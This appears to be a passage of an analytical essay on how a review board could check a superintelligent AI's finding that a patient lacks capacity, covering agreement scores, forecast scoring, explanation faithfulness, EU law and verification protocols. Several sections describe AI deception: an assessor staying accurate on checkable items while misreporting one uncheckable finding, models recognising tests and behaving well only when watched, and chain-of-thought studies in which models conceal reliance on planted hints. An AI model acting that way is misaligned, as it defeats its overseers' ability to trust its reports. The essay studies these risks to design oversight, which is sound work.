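The overall percentages overstate how well the models agreed with the board, because a program that recommended full guardianship for everyone would have matched it in 65.8 per cent of cases, with a kappa of zero. The models did much better than that, and their kappas are in the range found between psychiatrists in some studies. The differences between the three models were not statistically significant.

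The three models did worst where the board had chosen guardianship on request. They gave 81 answers about those 27 people, and 59 differed from the board's, most often by recommending full guardianship. Recommending full guardianship here is a serious error for the person, because it replaces a measure she can ask for with one that a court imposes on her.

The summaries didn't state whether the person had asked for guardianship, because the court records didn't reliably show it. Article 408 depends on a request, so the missing information could explain why a model avoided it. It doesn't explain why the model instead chose full guardianship under Article 405, which requires a mental illness or deficiency, when 14 of the 27 people had no documented diagnosis. Aydogan and colleagues think the missing information and the models' tendency to give diagnoses and impairments too much weight both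 contributed.

The study's safety check should have detected this, since it flagged any answer that recommended full guardianship without clear justification or didn't properly consider a less restrictive measure. It flagged four of 702 answers. Perhaps most of the recommendations were defensible on the information in the summaries, in which case the board's choice is a poor standard for judging them. Or perhaps the models justified the wrong measure well enough to satisfy specialists who were looking for that mistake. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone who has to review an AI's finding.

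In a smaller part of the study, two forensic specialists judged 60 of the cases, first from the summaries alone and later with a model's recommendation and its reasons. They revised their initial opinion in 13.3 per cent of the unaided reviews and 6.7 per cent of the aided ones. Aydogan and colleagues cautiously suggest that the AI made the specialists more consistent. If the model drew their attention to the important facts at the start, they would have had less to correct later.

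Deference would produce the same figures, because a specialist who simply adopts the model's answer has nothing to revise. The two specialists rated their trust in the AI at 5 out of 7. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing what the specialists did when the model was wrong, which calls for proper tests of deference. The unaided reviews also always came first, so the specialists may have revised less the second time because they had already seen the cases. And with only two specialists, one person's habits could account for much of the difference.

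The whole study is also limited because the models only read what doctors had written after examining the person, and didn't interview anybody themselves. Those notes could include a psychiatrist's remark that the person's insight and judgement were impaired. The researchers removed phrases that gave away the board's conclusion, but they couldn't exclude subtler hints in the wording. The results therefore show that a chatbot can often classify a case much as a board did when it has doctors' observations to work from.

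### Why matching people can't show that an AI surpasses them

Even a perfect score against the Ordu board would not have shown that a model was better than the board. Suppose a panel of experts judges 90 of 100 patients correctly, and an AI agrees with the panel on 90 of the 100. The AI may be right in all 100 cases, if its ten disagreements are the ten cases the panel got wrong. Or it may be right in only 80, if it repeats the panel's ten mistakes and adds ten of its own. An AI that copied the panel would agree on all 100 and be right in 90. Scored by agreement, the flawless AI would therefore rank below the copy and tie with the AI that was right in only 80 cases.

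A reviewer is worse off than this, because she doesn't know that the panel is right 90 times in 100. In the Ordu study, no second board examined the same people, so nobody can say whether another board would have done much better than 86.3 per cent or worse.

The choice of experts also changes the score. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, a psychiatrist and a geriatrician rated people's reasoning fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.65. But when a forensic psychiatrist and a medico-legal doctor rated people's ability to express a choice, the correlation was −0.01, so one doctor's ratings did not help predict the other's. An AI could therefore score well or badly depending on which doctor's ratings it was compared with.

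Some researchers deal with unreliable references by keeping only the cases on which experts agree. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* describes an AI tool that flags incapacity in older emergency patients. Three clinicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the researchers scored the tool only on cases where all three clearly agreed. This gives a cleaner reference, but it removes the doubtful cases, which are the most likely to end up before a board. A high score on the remaining cases would give the Board little information about a contested finding.

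Assessors with similar scores can also make different mistakes. The Central Institute of Mental Health's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* describes an experiment in which ten language models and 108 German clinicians, most of them early in their careers, rated 100 psychiatric features in each of three simulated interviews. The two best models averaged 72 per cent accuracy and the clinicians 68. But the clinicians, who could watch the video, tended to infer a feature from incomplete information, while the model, which had only a transcript, more often answered that it couldn't tell. If a board and an AI assessor differed in this way, their disagreements would be worth investigating, but the scores alone wouldn't show who was right.

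Experts can sometimes recognise a better judgement than the one they made, so the AI can be partly tested even without an agreed answer. When it disagrees with a panel, the panel could reconsider the case with the AI's reasons and might find that it had overlooked something in the transcript. If the panel often conceded such points, that would be some evidence that the AI was the better assessor. The evidence would be stronger if the concessions rested on something anyone could verify, such as a question nobody had asked. But a superintelligence might also be better than any human at persuading people of things that aren't true, so frequent concessions alone wouldn't show whether the AI had better judgement or was just more persuasive.

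If Ms A shows no sign of illness yet, five human assessors might all find her capable. The AI's finding that she lacks capacity would then contradict the only reference available. Either the AI would have detected an inability that no human could see, or it would have made a mistake, and its past agreement with human assessors would not help to decide which.

### What the Board could score instead

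The finding itself can't be checked against an agreed answer, but the AI could make related predictions that can be tested. It might give a 90 per cent chance that Ms A will be unable to describe in her own words how refusing could turn out badly, even after a fresh explanation with pictures. Someone can then give her the explanation and see whether she can. The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Ms A can't describe the risk, the AI's penalty is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If she can, it is 0.9², or 0.81. Always answering 50 per cent would give a penalty of 0.25, so an AI needs some relevant knowledge to do better, and false confidence is penalised heavily. The Ordu study couldn't supply a Brier score because the researchers asked the models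 for a category, not a probability.

If the AI assessor made 300 independent predictions of one kind without an error, the Board could be about 95 per cent confident that the assessor's true error rate on such predictions was below 1 per cent. The Board wouldn't need to understand how the assessor had made them.

However, the record can be unreliable or incomplete. If the AI also gives the explanation, it could make its own forecast come true by explaining badly, so somebody else should explain. Once Ms A has the implant, nobody can find out whether she would have developed dementia without it, so the record would have to come from people who never had one, and they may differ from her. The AI's claim about the next ten years also can't be scored in time for a hearing next week.

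Even if the AI predicted perfectly which patients will fail to describe a risk, it could be wrong to conclude that all of them are unable to appreciate it, because some may not trust the person asking and others may find the question insulting. An excellent record would justify confidence in the AI's predictions of what Ms A will say and do, but the Board would still have to consider whether that amounts to incapacity. How much a known error rate should affect the final decision is a question for when the Board considers overruling the AI's finding.

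Repeat testing is easier to arrange but provides weaker evidence. When Aydogan and colleagues gave the models the same 234 summaries a month later, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 97 per cent of its answers and the other two repeated 94 per cent. This consistency shows that the answers were not close to random, but it is no evidence that they were correct. Gemini's answers had differed from the board's in 32 cases the first time. Only about seven of its answers changed in total, so roughly 25 or more of those 32 must have stayed the same.

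Rewording the cases is a more demanding test, because it checks whether the AI reacts to the facts or to how they are presented. Aydogan and colleagues didn't try it, and they warn against assuming that the models would have passed, since a small change of wording can alter the meaning of a legal text. They add that language models are known to react to minor changes in a prompt's wording, and that these reactions may not follow the rules lawyers use to interpret a text.

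This test can expose errors without an answer key. Suppose the Board has 100 cases, each written in two versions that differ only in irrelevant details, and the AI reaches opposite findings in ten of the pairs. One finding in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the AI has made at least ten errors in 200 findings, even if nobody can say which ones. As with the two researchers at the Maudsley, this is only a minimum, because an AI that was consistently prejudiced against people who fear surgery would pass every time.

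The Board could use a variant to test for the bias that the Maudsley clinicians suspected in themselves. It could give the AI a version of Ms A's interview in which she shows the same grasp of the facts but accepts the implant. If the AI then found her capable, it would seem to have based its finding of incapacity on her refusal rather than on evidence about her abilities. The AI might defend this by appealing to the sliding scale that Cairns and colleagues favoured, on which a finding of incapacity becomes more likely as the risks of the patient's choice increase, since refusing may be riskier than accepting. But it would then have to say that it was applying such a scale, and the Board could decide whether the law allows it.

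### An accurate assessor may still be dishonest

All these tests measure competence, but a competent assessor may not report what it believes. A human expert's good record is usually evidence of both competence and honesty, because keeping up a deception for years is difficult and risky. A superintelligence might find it easy. If it wanted Ms A to have the implant for reasons of its own, it would do well to keep a perfect record by being accurate about everything the Board could check, and to misreport only her ability to appreciate the consequences.

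AI developers already face a version of this problem and haven't solved it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

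Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. They were also considering catastrophes, which are very different from a slanted opinion about one woman's refusal of surgery. Still, these were specialists with access to confidential material, and the evidence did not allow them to be confident in the models' aims, so a board with a week to prepare would be unlikely to do better.

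Their main reason for reassurance would also disappear in Ms A's case, because a superintelligence is by definition not limited in the way that reassured them. The Board would therefore need direct evidence about its aims, which tests of its behaviour may not provide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that they may notice more often than it believes when they are being tested. An assessor that can tell a test from a real hearing could be honest in every test. The Board would then have a long and accurate record of how the AI behaves when it knows that someone will check its answers, but nobody can check its finding about Ms A's capacity in that way.

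## What reasons to demand and what they show

A track record can't settle whether the AI is right about Ms A's capacity, so the Board will want to hear its reasons. An explanation can show Ms A what she has to dispute, help the Board find mistakes, and show whether the AI applied the correct legal test. A large capability gap between the AI and its human reviewers undermines some of these purposes much more than others.

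Reasons remain most useful for showing that the AI applied the right test. Ontario's statutory test is short and was written for people to apply, so the Board can check, without following the neurology, whether the AI mistook a person's disbelief for inability.

Ms A also keeps most of her ability to contest the finding. She needs to know what evidence the AI relied on, but not how it combined that evidence. Suppose it relied on her silence when it asked about nursing homes. She can reply that her mother had died in one that week, which the AI may not have known. But she needs the real grounds, or she will spend the hearing rebutting a reason that didn't affect the finding.

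When reasons come from a superintelligence, they lose the most value for finding mistakes. Its mistakes would probably be less obvious than those in *Starson* and would lie in steps that the Board can't follow. A fluent explanation might make those steps look sound. The Board may be able to test some of the steps without understanding them, but it can't do that just by reading an explanation.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

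An explanation is plausible if a sensible listener would find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the conclusion. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat these as distinct properties and warn that explanations optimised for plausibility may mislead people. A manager who turns down an applicant because of his accent may say that the applicant lacks experience. That explanation is plausible and may even be true, but it isn't faithful, because theّ accent was the reason for the rejection.

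The Board should care whether an assessor reached its conclusion before it found its reasons. The observations an assessor cites support a capacity finding only if they give a fair picture of the patient, and an assessor that began with the conclusion may have picked the observations to fit it. A mathematical proof is different, because it is no worse if the mathematician guessed the theorem before proving it.

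### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test whether it is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time.

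*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports a test of this kind on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and four versions of Gemini. Each model got 60 hard science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four earlier attempts. The text around each question contained a simple hint that gave a wrong answer. The researchers measured how often the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points, for two open models, to 38 points, for GPT-5.5.

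Dhoot and colleagues also tried hints that hid the wrong answer behind a calculation. Most models then followed the hint without saying so only about as often as they chose that answer by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed such hints often, but it nearly always said so. This is probably because a model that has to write out the calculation to use a hint can't hide that it used it. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that models may be less inclined to follow a hint once they have to reason about it explicitly.

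This is good news about present models, but it may not carry over to a superintelligence, because the protection only works when a model has to write out its reasoning. When the hint required multiplying large numbers, most of the models needed to write out the working, but writing it out raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. A superintelligence could presumably assess Ms A without writing anything down, so it wouldn't have to reveal its real reasons. It might reveal them anyway, as models in the experiment often mentioned a hint that they could have used silently. The researchers suspect that training has entrenched this habit, but warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

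Training can also teach a model to hide a hint's influence. The same researchers tested an open model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of its training. At an early stage, it often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint differed, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After later training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it tended to look for an argument that led to the hinted answer and present that argument as its own.

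*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem and told that the answer was 4. Its working included an intermediate value of 0.8, which it had chosen because that value would lead to 4. An AI that had already decided that Ms A lacked capacity could slant its account of her interview in the same way.

Hint experiments show that a chain of thought can be easy to read without being a record of why the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model may keep writing its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. But hint experiments don't prove that models usually hide their reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* itself notes a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A planted clue in a science quiz is also very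 different from an interview with a patient. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions a study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than other models, though it used only one kind of hint.

### Explanations and wrong answers

An unfaithful explanation would do less damage if people could tell when the answer was wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether high-school graduates could do this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

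| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided argument persuasive but not informative, though their figures suggest it was somewhat informative. People who saw only the answer accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the one-sided argument widened the gap to 16 points. A board that improved in this way would be doing more meaningful review. But if the finding about Ms A is wrong, the explanation would also make the board more likely to accept it, leaving her worse off than if there had been no explanation. The difference between 54.2 and 58.0 per cent is only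 about four judgements, however, so it could be chance.

Participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. A different model wrote the one-sided argument after the AI had answered, solely to defend that answer. Participants still rated the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of responses, compared with 56.5 per cent for the AI's full reasoning.

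Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared to make people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clear benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw the AI's explanation avoided 47.5 per cent of its errors, against 27.5 per cent for people who saw only its answer. They also agreed with it more often when it was right. Reviews of research on clinicians are also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones, but not always.

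One possible reason for the LSAT result is that such questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check the explanation against the text. If so, the Board will find explanations most useful when they cite something in Ms A's records, and least useful when it would have to accept a prediction.

The Board would also have to judge the AI without ever learning whether its findings were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the correct chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the incorrect one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the correct chatbot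 persuaded them 38 per cent of the time, no better than the incorrect one at 48 per cent.

Conversation was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. The Board therefore has a reason to get the AI's explanation in writing before anyone questions the AI. If the AI later offers a different reason because the first one failed, everyone can see the change.

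### What European law requires

EU law wouldn't protect Ms A in Ontario, but it shows what a legal right to an explanation can include. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22, along with its significance and likely consequences for her.

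The most important ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, she received information showing that her credit standing was very good. The firm also said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. She could hardly contest that explanation, since it pointed to the opposite result.

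The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes this close to a demand for faithfulness. The person has to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

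The ruling is less helpful for checking whether an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had suggested disclosing other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could see whether the stated rule fitted them. The EU Court did not make such disclosure automatic, because other people's data raises privacy problems that a regulator or court has to weigh.

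Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to interpret the output correctly, notice their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. It is doubtful that anyone could do this with a superintelligence, and the article doesn't specify what should happen if nobody can. It also doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

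Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them, and of the AI's role in it. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system must give this explanation even if a human made the final decision. Article 22 is weaker here, because a company may escape it by involving a person. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only Annex III systems. The rules for classifying those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much use anyone can make of Article 86 before then. An AI that assesses capacity might never come under it, because capacity assessment isn't clearly on the Annex III list. If such an AI counted as a medical device instead, Article 14 would eventually apply but Article 86 would not.

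### What to demand for Ms A

Ms A's lawyer could ask the AI to put six things in writing before the hearing:

1. The exact decision it assessed. This should be whether to refuse this implant now, since a finding about "her neurological care" would be too broad.
2. The ability it thinks she lacks. If that is appreciation, the AI should name the consequence she can't appreciate and say why it thinks she is unable to do so, as opposed to unwilling to believe the prediction.
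3. The observations it relied on, with the place in the recording where each one occurs.
4. What change in her answers would have reversed the finding.
5. What support it tried, including who explained the choice to her, how many times and in what form, and whether her answers improved.
6. The best case against the finding.

Asking for the best case against the finding has some experimental support. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Asking for the opposing case should also bring out observations that the AI left out of its own case. The AI could write a weak case against itself, which is a reason to give the job to a separate advocate.

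The most useful question is probably what would have reversed the finding, because the Board can test the answer. A weak answer might read: "Ms A would have capacity if she showed genuine insight into her condition and weighed the benefits of the implant appropriately." Nobody could tell from this what she would have to say. "Appropriately" might even mean accepting the implant.

An adequate answer might read: "I asked Ms A four times what could happen to her if she refused. Each time she said that nothing could, because only people who worry about dementia get it. If she had said that she might develop dementia and need daily care, I would have found her capable, even if she thought this unlikely and still refused." With this answer, her lawyer knows which four replies to look up, and the Board can ask Ms A the question again. The answer also shows that the AI doesn't require her to agree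 with its prediction. It makes the best case against the finding easier to see too, because Ms A also said that she would rather take her chances, which suggests she knows there is a risk.

The adequate answer could still misstate why the AI found her incapable. But an AI, unlike a psychiatrist, can assess the same interview again with no memory of the first time. The Board could have someone replace those four answers in the transcript and run the assessment 30 times. If the AI still found her incapable in most of the runs, the four answers didn't decide the finding.

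Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Would this change your answer?* to find out why language models behave unexpectedly. In one case, a model asked for a light-hearted comedy wrote a story of psychological decline instead. The cause was a character's line, "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the researchers changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy. A casual phrase in Ms A's interview might influence a capacity finding in the same way, and she would never think to challenge it.

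Their other results suggest that the Board should run the test, not just rely on the AI's account of what would change its finding. When they trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong. Tools that read a model's internal activity also didn't help another AI predict which edits would matter. These were present-day models. A superintelligence might explain its own behaviour much more accurately, but it might also recognise an edited transcript as a test.

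### When the real reasons are too complicated to follow

Suppose the AI's finding depends on thousands of small cues in Ms A's speech, such as the length of her pauses and the order in which she recalls things. The Board couldn't follow a full, accurate account, but a simpler summary that gave three reasons might leave out what decided the matter. MacIntyre and colleagues note that a doctor using such a system wouldn't know which factors it had weighed heavily or omitted. They mention a study in which AI models could identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, often when experts couldn't. A model could therefore base a capacity finding partly on race, and a neat summary wouldn't show this.

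The dilemma is sometimes less severe than it looks, because an explanation can leave out a great deal and still identify what mattered. If changing the three stated grounds reverses the finding in nearly every run, the Board has good evidence that the finding depends on them. It can't be sure that nothing else mattered, since some other change might also have reversed the finding. But if the finding stays the same after all three grounds are removed, the summary has left out something decisive, and the AI may be unable to explain it in terms the Board could understand.

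One reply is that such a finding shouldn't bind Ms A at all. The law partly supports this, since it presumes she has capacity and puts the burden of proof on whoever says otherwise. A party who offers reasons the Board can't follow arguably hasn't met that burden.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses John Rawls's view that political power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can follow the justification for it. Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to the AI. For Raz, an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and people may be able to judge this from its record without understanding its reasoning. But as Rost notes, they must still be able to evaluate its performance. Nobody can do that for capacity findings, because there are no agreed answers to check them against, so the AI's record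 can't justify its authority when its reasons fail to.

The wording of the test also helps Ms A, because it covers only reasonably foreseeable consequences, and a consequence that the AI can't explain even to the Board can hardly count as one. But the consequence might be easy to explain and only the evidence that she can't grasp it obscure.

The rule would harm some people who do lack capacity. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 capacity findings and can't justify 50 of them in terms a board can follow, but 45 of those 50 are right. The rule would give five people back a right they should never have lost, but it would also leave 45 people to make dangerous decisions they lack the capacity to make. MacIntyre and colleagues compare ignoring a well-proven AI to a doctor ignoring a radiologist's reading of a scan. The comparison is imperfect, because surgery or a biopsy can often show whether the radiologist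 was right. Still, the 45 people would be harmed whether or not anyone could identify them.

The drawback of requiring ordinary reasons would probably arise mainly in borderline cases. An assessor can easily explain to a board why a delirious patient who doesn't know she is in hospital lacks capacity. An assessor is more likely to run out of ordinary reasons with someone like Ms A, who seems well and can discuss her choice. Human assessors often disagree about where to draw the line in such cases, so it is less clear that enforcing the AI's finding would protect her from anything other than her own preference.

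A second problem is harder to avoid. If findings bind only when a board finds the reasons easy to follow, developers will have an incentive to train assessors to give reasons that boards like. A finding could then bind because the AI made up a plausible reason for it, while one from an AI that admitted it couldn't explain itself would not. The Board would have to test the stated reasons against edited interviews before relying on them. It could also treat an unexplained finding as a warning and have someone explain the implant to Ms A again and reassess her. The decision would stay with her in the meantime.

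## Which evidence a weaker reviewer can check

The Board can't tell whether the AI's reasons are sound by reading them. But people can sometimes check an argument that none of them can follow, as mathematicians did in November 2026 with an argument about the most famous open problem in their subject.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical proof. There was no ordinary paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the organisations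 behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People could read the statement Claude was supposed to prove, even though they couldn't read the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. So other people had written the statement before Claude proved it. If Claude had written its own version, it could have proved something easier under the same name.

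Checking a Lean proof takes no talent, because a small core program, the kernel, applies fixed rules of logic to every step, regardless of how Claude came up with it or whether a human would ever have thought of it. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of it exist in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug at once.

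Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes one independent check. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an unproved assumption. A second kernel, written separately by other programmers, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind the theorems and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the same company, but the results came from the kernels and didn't depend on Claude's judgement. The scripts are public, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others ran their own checks. According to Mint, the Lean community also guarded against a dishonest prover by working from an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

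None of this explained the proof to anyone, and mathematicians can be sure that the theorem is true long before they know why. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with AI help, but its second version still derives the central inequality from thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

The Board would be glad to be in that position with Ms A, but it isn't. Torres lists four questions about such proofs that show why, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted about a week earlier. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but only people can answer the first.

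With a capacity finding, nearly all the difficulty is in the first question. Nobody has defined "able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences" precisely enough to prevent disagreement, and the judges in *Starson* split six to three although they agreed on the legal test. Reviewers also have no agreed answer to compare a finding with.

The AI could still write its finding in Lean, with the 40 premises as axioms and a rule that leads from them to incapacity. Lean's kernel would confirm that the conclusion follows, but the Board would learn nothing about whether the premises are true or the rule is good law. The only benefit would be that Lean can list every axiom a result depends on, so the AI couldn't rely on any other premise without declaring it.

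### How a weak checker can test a stronger prover

Lean's kernel checks everything, but a reviewer with less time can sometimes do nearly as well by checking at random. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices, which are tables of numbers, and reports that A times B is C. Redoing the multiplication would be slow, but Rusins Freivalds published a faster check in 1977. The reviewer picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B, and multiplies the result by A. She then multiplies the original column by C and compares the two results. They always match if C is right, and they differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere. This holds even if the AI chose the error to avoid detection, because C was fixed before she picked the column. A wrong answer passes five of these tests at most one time in 32.

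In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and reaches a reliable verdict. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues adapt the theory to a verifier who is a person questioning a language model and may get tired or misread a number.

They build the review out of local checks, each a small test of one part of a finding that a reviewer can carry out without following the whole argument. In their running example, an AI has drawn up a conference timetable and claims that it has no clashes. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement the timetable has to meet, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. She then draws one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If a speaker's keynote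 runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and her panel starts at 10:15, the organiser has found a clash without needing to be able to build a timetable herself.

One failed check ends the review and the organiser rejects the claim. Each pass counts as evidence for it. The evidence starts at 1, and a pass multiplies it by

1 / (1 − c(1 − q))

where q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and c is the lowest chance that the organiser does the check properly. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that she is prepared to run. If she runs out of time first, she rejects it.

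For the matrix test, q is one half, so each pass doubles the evidence if the reviewer makes no mistakes. If she will tolerate a 5 per cent risk of accepting a false claim, the evidence needs to reach 20, and five passes bring it to 32. If she can count on doing only nine checks in ten properly, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1.82. Five passes then bring it to 19.9, so she needs a sixth. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this threshold, a false claim gets through at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever strategy the AI uses, including a dishonest one.

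A true claim also has to pass every check. Even if the AI answers every question adequately, the model guarantees a true claim only a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of passing six such checks. This is a worst case, in which every slip by the reviewer counts against the claim. Adding checks makes her less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one, and for some reviews no number of checks keeps both risks low enough.

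In this model, rejecting a claim means only that the AI failed to establish it in the time available, not that it is false. This suits capacity law, because the burden of proof is on whoever says Ms A lacks capacity.

Random checks work badly when faults are rare. If a timetable breaks just one of 100 requirements, a random check lands on that requirement one time in 100. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who does 90 per cent of her checks properly would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5 per cent standard. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. She can also follow up suspicious answers, but these questions add no evidence in the model, since the AI may have steered her towards them. If only one check in five is random, she needs 1,663 passed checks.

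Nobody has yet tested the method on human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model freely questioned another, without the random draws or the threshold. On a set of hard science questions, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder set, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. That difference may be chance, but a board with that record would not be reviewing meaningfully. A different pair did better on the same questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct first answers and 37 per cent of its wrong ones.

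One explanation Zhang and colleagues offer for Haiku's failure is that it challenged only the claims it partly understood. Board members would be tempted to do the same, which is a good reason to choose what they check at random.

The model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and Zhang and colleagues expressly exclude contested judgements. This rules out its most obvious use here, testing the claim "Ms A lacks capacity", because that claim is at least partly a contested judgement. The Board can still test the claim "Every factual premise on this list is true".

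### Checking Ms A's 40 premises

Assume for now that all 40 premises are either true or false, that the Board can check any of them, and that four are false. The Board draws ten at random. The first false premise escapes if it is among the 30 that the Board didn't draw, which has a probability of 30/40. If it escapes, the second has a 29/39 chance of escaping as well, and so on. The chance that the Board finds at least one is therefore

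1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37) = 0.70

In general, with N premises of which F are false, n checks find at least one false premise with probability

1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)

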